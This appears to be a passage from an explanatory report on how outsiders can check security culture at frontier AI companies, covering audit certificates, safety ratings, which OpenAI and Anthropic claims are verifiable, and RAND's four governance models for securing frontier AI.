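A company subject to the Illinois audit could do a practice run in 2027. It would probably find promises that nobody can test, such as "regular" training for "relevant" staff, and still have time to rewrite them.

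### What a certificate leaves open

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing information security within a stated scope. A certificate that covers the systems behind a company's chatbot may exclude the cluster where researchers train the next model. Certificates normally last three years, with shorter checks in between. The company also lists which of the standard's controls it applies, and can leave some out if it explains why. Customers should ask for both the certificate and this list.

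A SOC 2 Type 1 report assesses the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they operated over a period, often several months to a year. Type 2 is much better evidence, though it doesn't cover the weeks after the period ends. The most useful part of a good report is the list of exceptions the accountant found, which a customer won't see by asking only whether the company "has SOC 2".

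Neither document normally shows that training changed anyone's behaviour. In the San Diego hospital trial, for example, having recently completed the annual course made no visible difference to whether staff clicked on phishing links. An auditor who checked only completion records would not have learned this.

**Example – one course, two findings**

Suppose 996 of a company's 1,000 employees have finished the insider-risk course. One auditor confirms from the records that the company trained its staff as promised. Another asks 20 researchers where they would report a strange approach from a recruiter, and eight don't know. Both findings are correct, but a customer who read only the first would think the programme was working. The second shows a problem the company can fix.

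According to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*, the UK code advises teaching staff about AI security risks and updating the training material as new threats emerge. An auditor can easily check when the material was updated, but needs interviews to find out whether engineers now give each AI agent its own account.

### Which company claims outsiders can check

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks. The state laws give readers a common list of topics for comparing the frameworks. For staff security, useful points to compare are which attackers each framework names, who can stop work, and whether it protects research knowledge as well as weights.

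Outsiders can confirm only some of the companies' statements about their own practices. The table shows whether they can confirm claims that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

| Claim | What an outsider can confirm | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a policy for staff who raise concerns | The text, which is public | Whether staff get answers on time |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards | Whether customers can use the model | Why leaders delayed it |
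| OpenAI keeps its most sensitive work in restricted repositories | Very little | Membership lists and access logs |
| Fewer people at Anthropic have standing access to systems with weights or customer data | Nothing without figures | Access lists from before and after the change |
| Most Anthropic teams met strict exit criteria | Nothing, because the criteria are not public | The criteria, and a new test of the same controls |

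Anthropic and OpenAI could make several of these claims checkable without helping an attacker. For example, Anthropic could publish the percentage by which standing access has fallen and have an auditor confirm it, without revealing who still has access or to which systems.

Some of the most revealing evidence comes from events that companies don't control, such as Linwei Ding's trial and Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI. This evidence is haphazard and appears only after something has gone wrong.

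### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses companies' risk management, let outsiders quickly compare companies. Both depend heavily on public documents, so they partly measure how much a company publishes. For instance, a rater can read OpenAI's public whistleblowing policy but can't give another company credit for a private one, even if it is better.

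That still gives companies a useful incentive to publish, but it makes a high score weak evidence that researchers lock their screens or that managers act on warnings. A company could also improve its score by rewriting a document without changing what staff do.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' voluntary commitments and practices with the EU Code measure by measure. The comparison is more informative than a single grade because readers can look up the topic they care about. But it uses the Code's third draft, so anyone relying on it should check each entry against the final text and the company's current framework.

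A rating is most useful for judging security culture when customers treat it as a list of questions to ask the company. For example, if a company scores badly on insider risk because it published nothing on the subject, a customer can ask to see its policy under a confidentiality agreement.

### RAND's four governance models

Governments could require much more than they do now. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts. They conclude that an effective system needs capable institutions, clear security requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. The Illinois law is fairly strong on verification but weak on requirements, because the auditor mostly checks whether the company kept promises it wrote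 itself.

RAND sets out four models for the United States. Its ratings below cover, in order, the level of security, the likelihood of compliance and how well the model limits the burden on industry. The column on culture is an inference from the powers each model would provide.

| Model | How it would work | What it could mean for checking culture | RAND's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator that inspects companies and tests their defences | Inspectors could interview staff privately and include deception in their tests | High, high, low |
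| Authorisation for federal use | Companies that want government business pass a third-party assessment | Assessors could require interviews, but only at companies that want the business | Medium, medium, medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, commissions audits and lists certified companies publicly | Experienced peers would know which habits matter, but might avoid criteria they would fail | Medium-low, medium-low, high |
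| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices, and the government offers intelligence, staff vetting and test attacks | Each company would judge its own culture | Low, low, high |

These ratings are expert judgements, and for culture in particular, their order could be less clear than the table suggests. Staff may do the minimum for an inspector but take more care over rules that their own industry helped to write, and Mitch and colleagues accept that industry involvement could produce more meaningful adherence. Government ownership also didn't prevent the false training records at the Oak Ridge nuclear site.

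Even a well-designed voluntary system lets the companies with the worst security culture stay out. A regulator could reduce box-ticking by writing some requirements as results. For example, it might require that staff report a simulated approach within a day, and let each company decide how to train them. Inspectors would then test reporting and spend less time counting completed courses.

The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, it is closer to self-regulation than to RAND's first model. The Illinois law suggests four questions about any auditor working under the accord: who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, whether staff can speak without their managers present, and how much of the report will be public.
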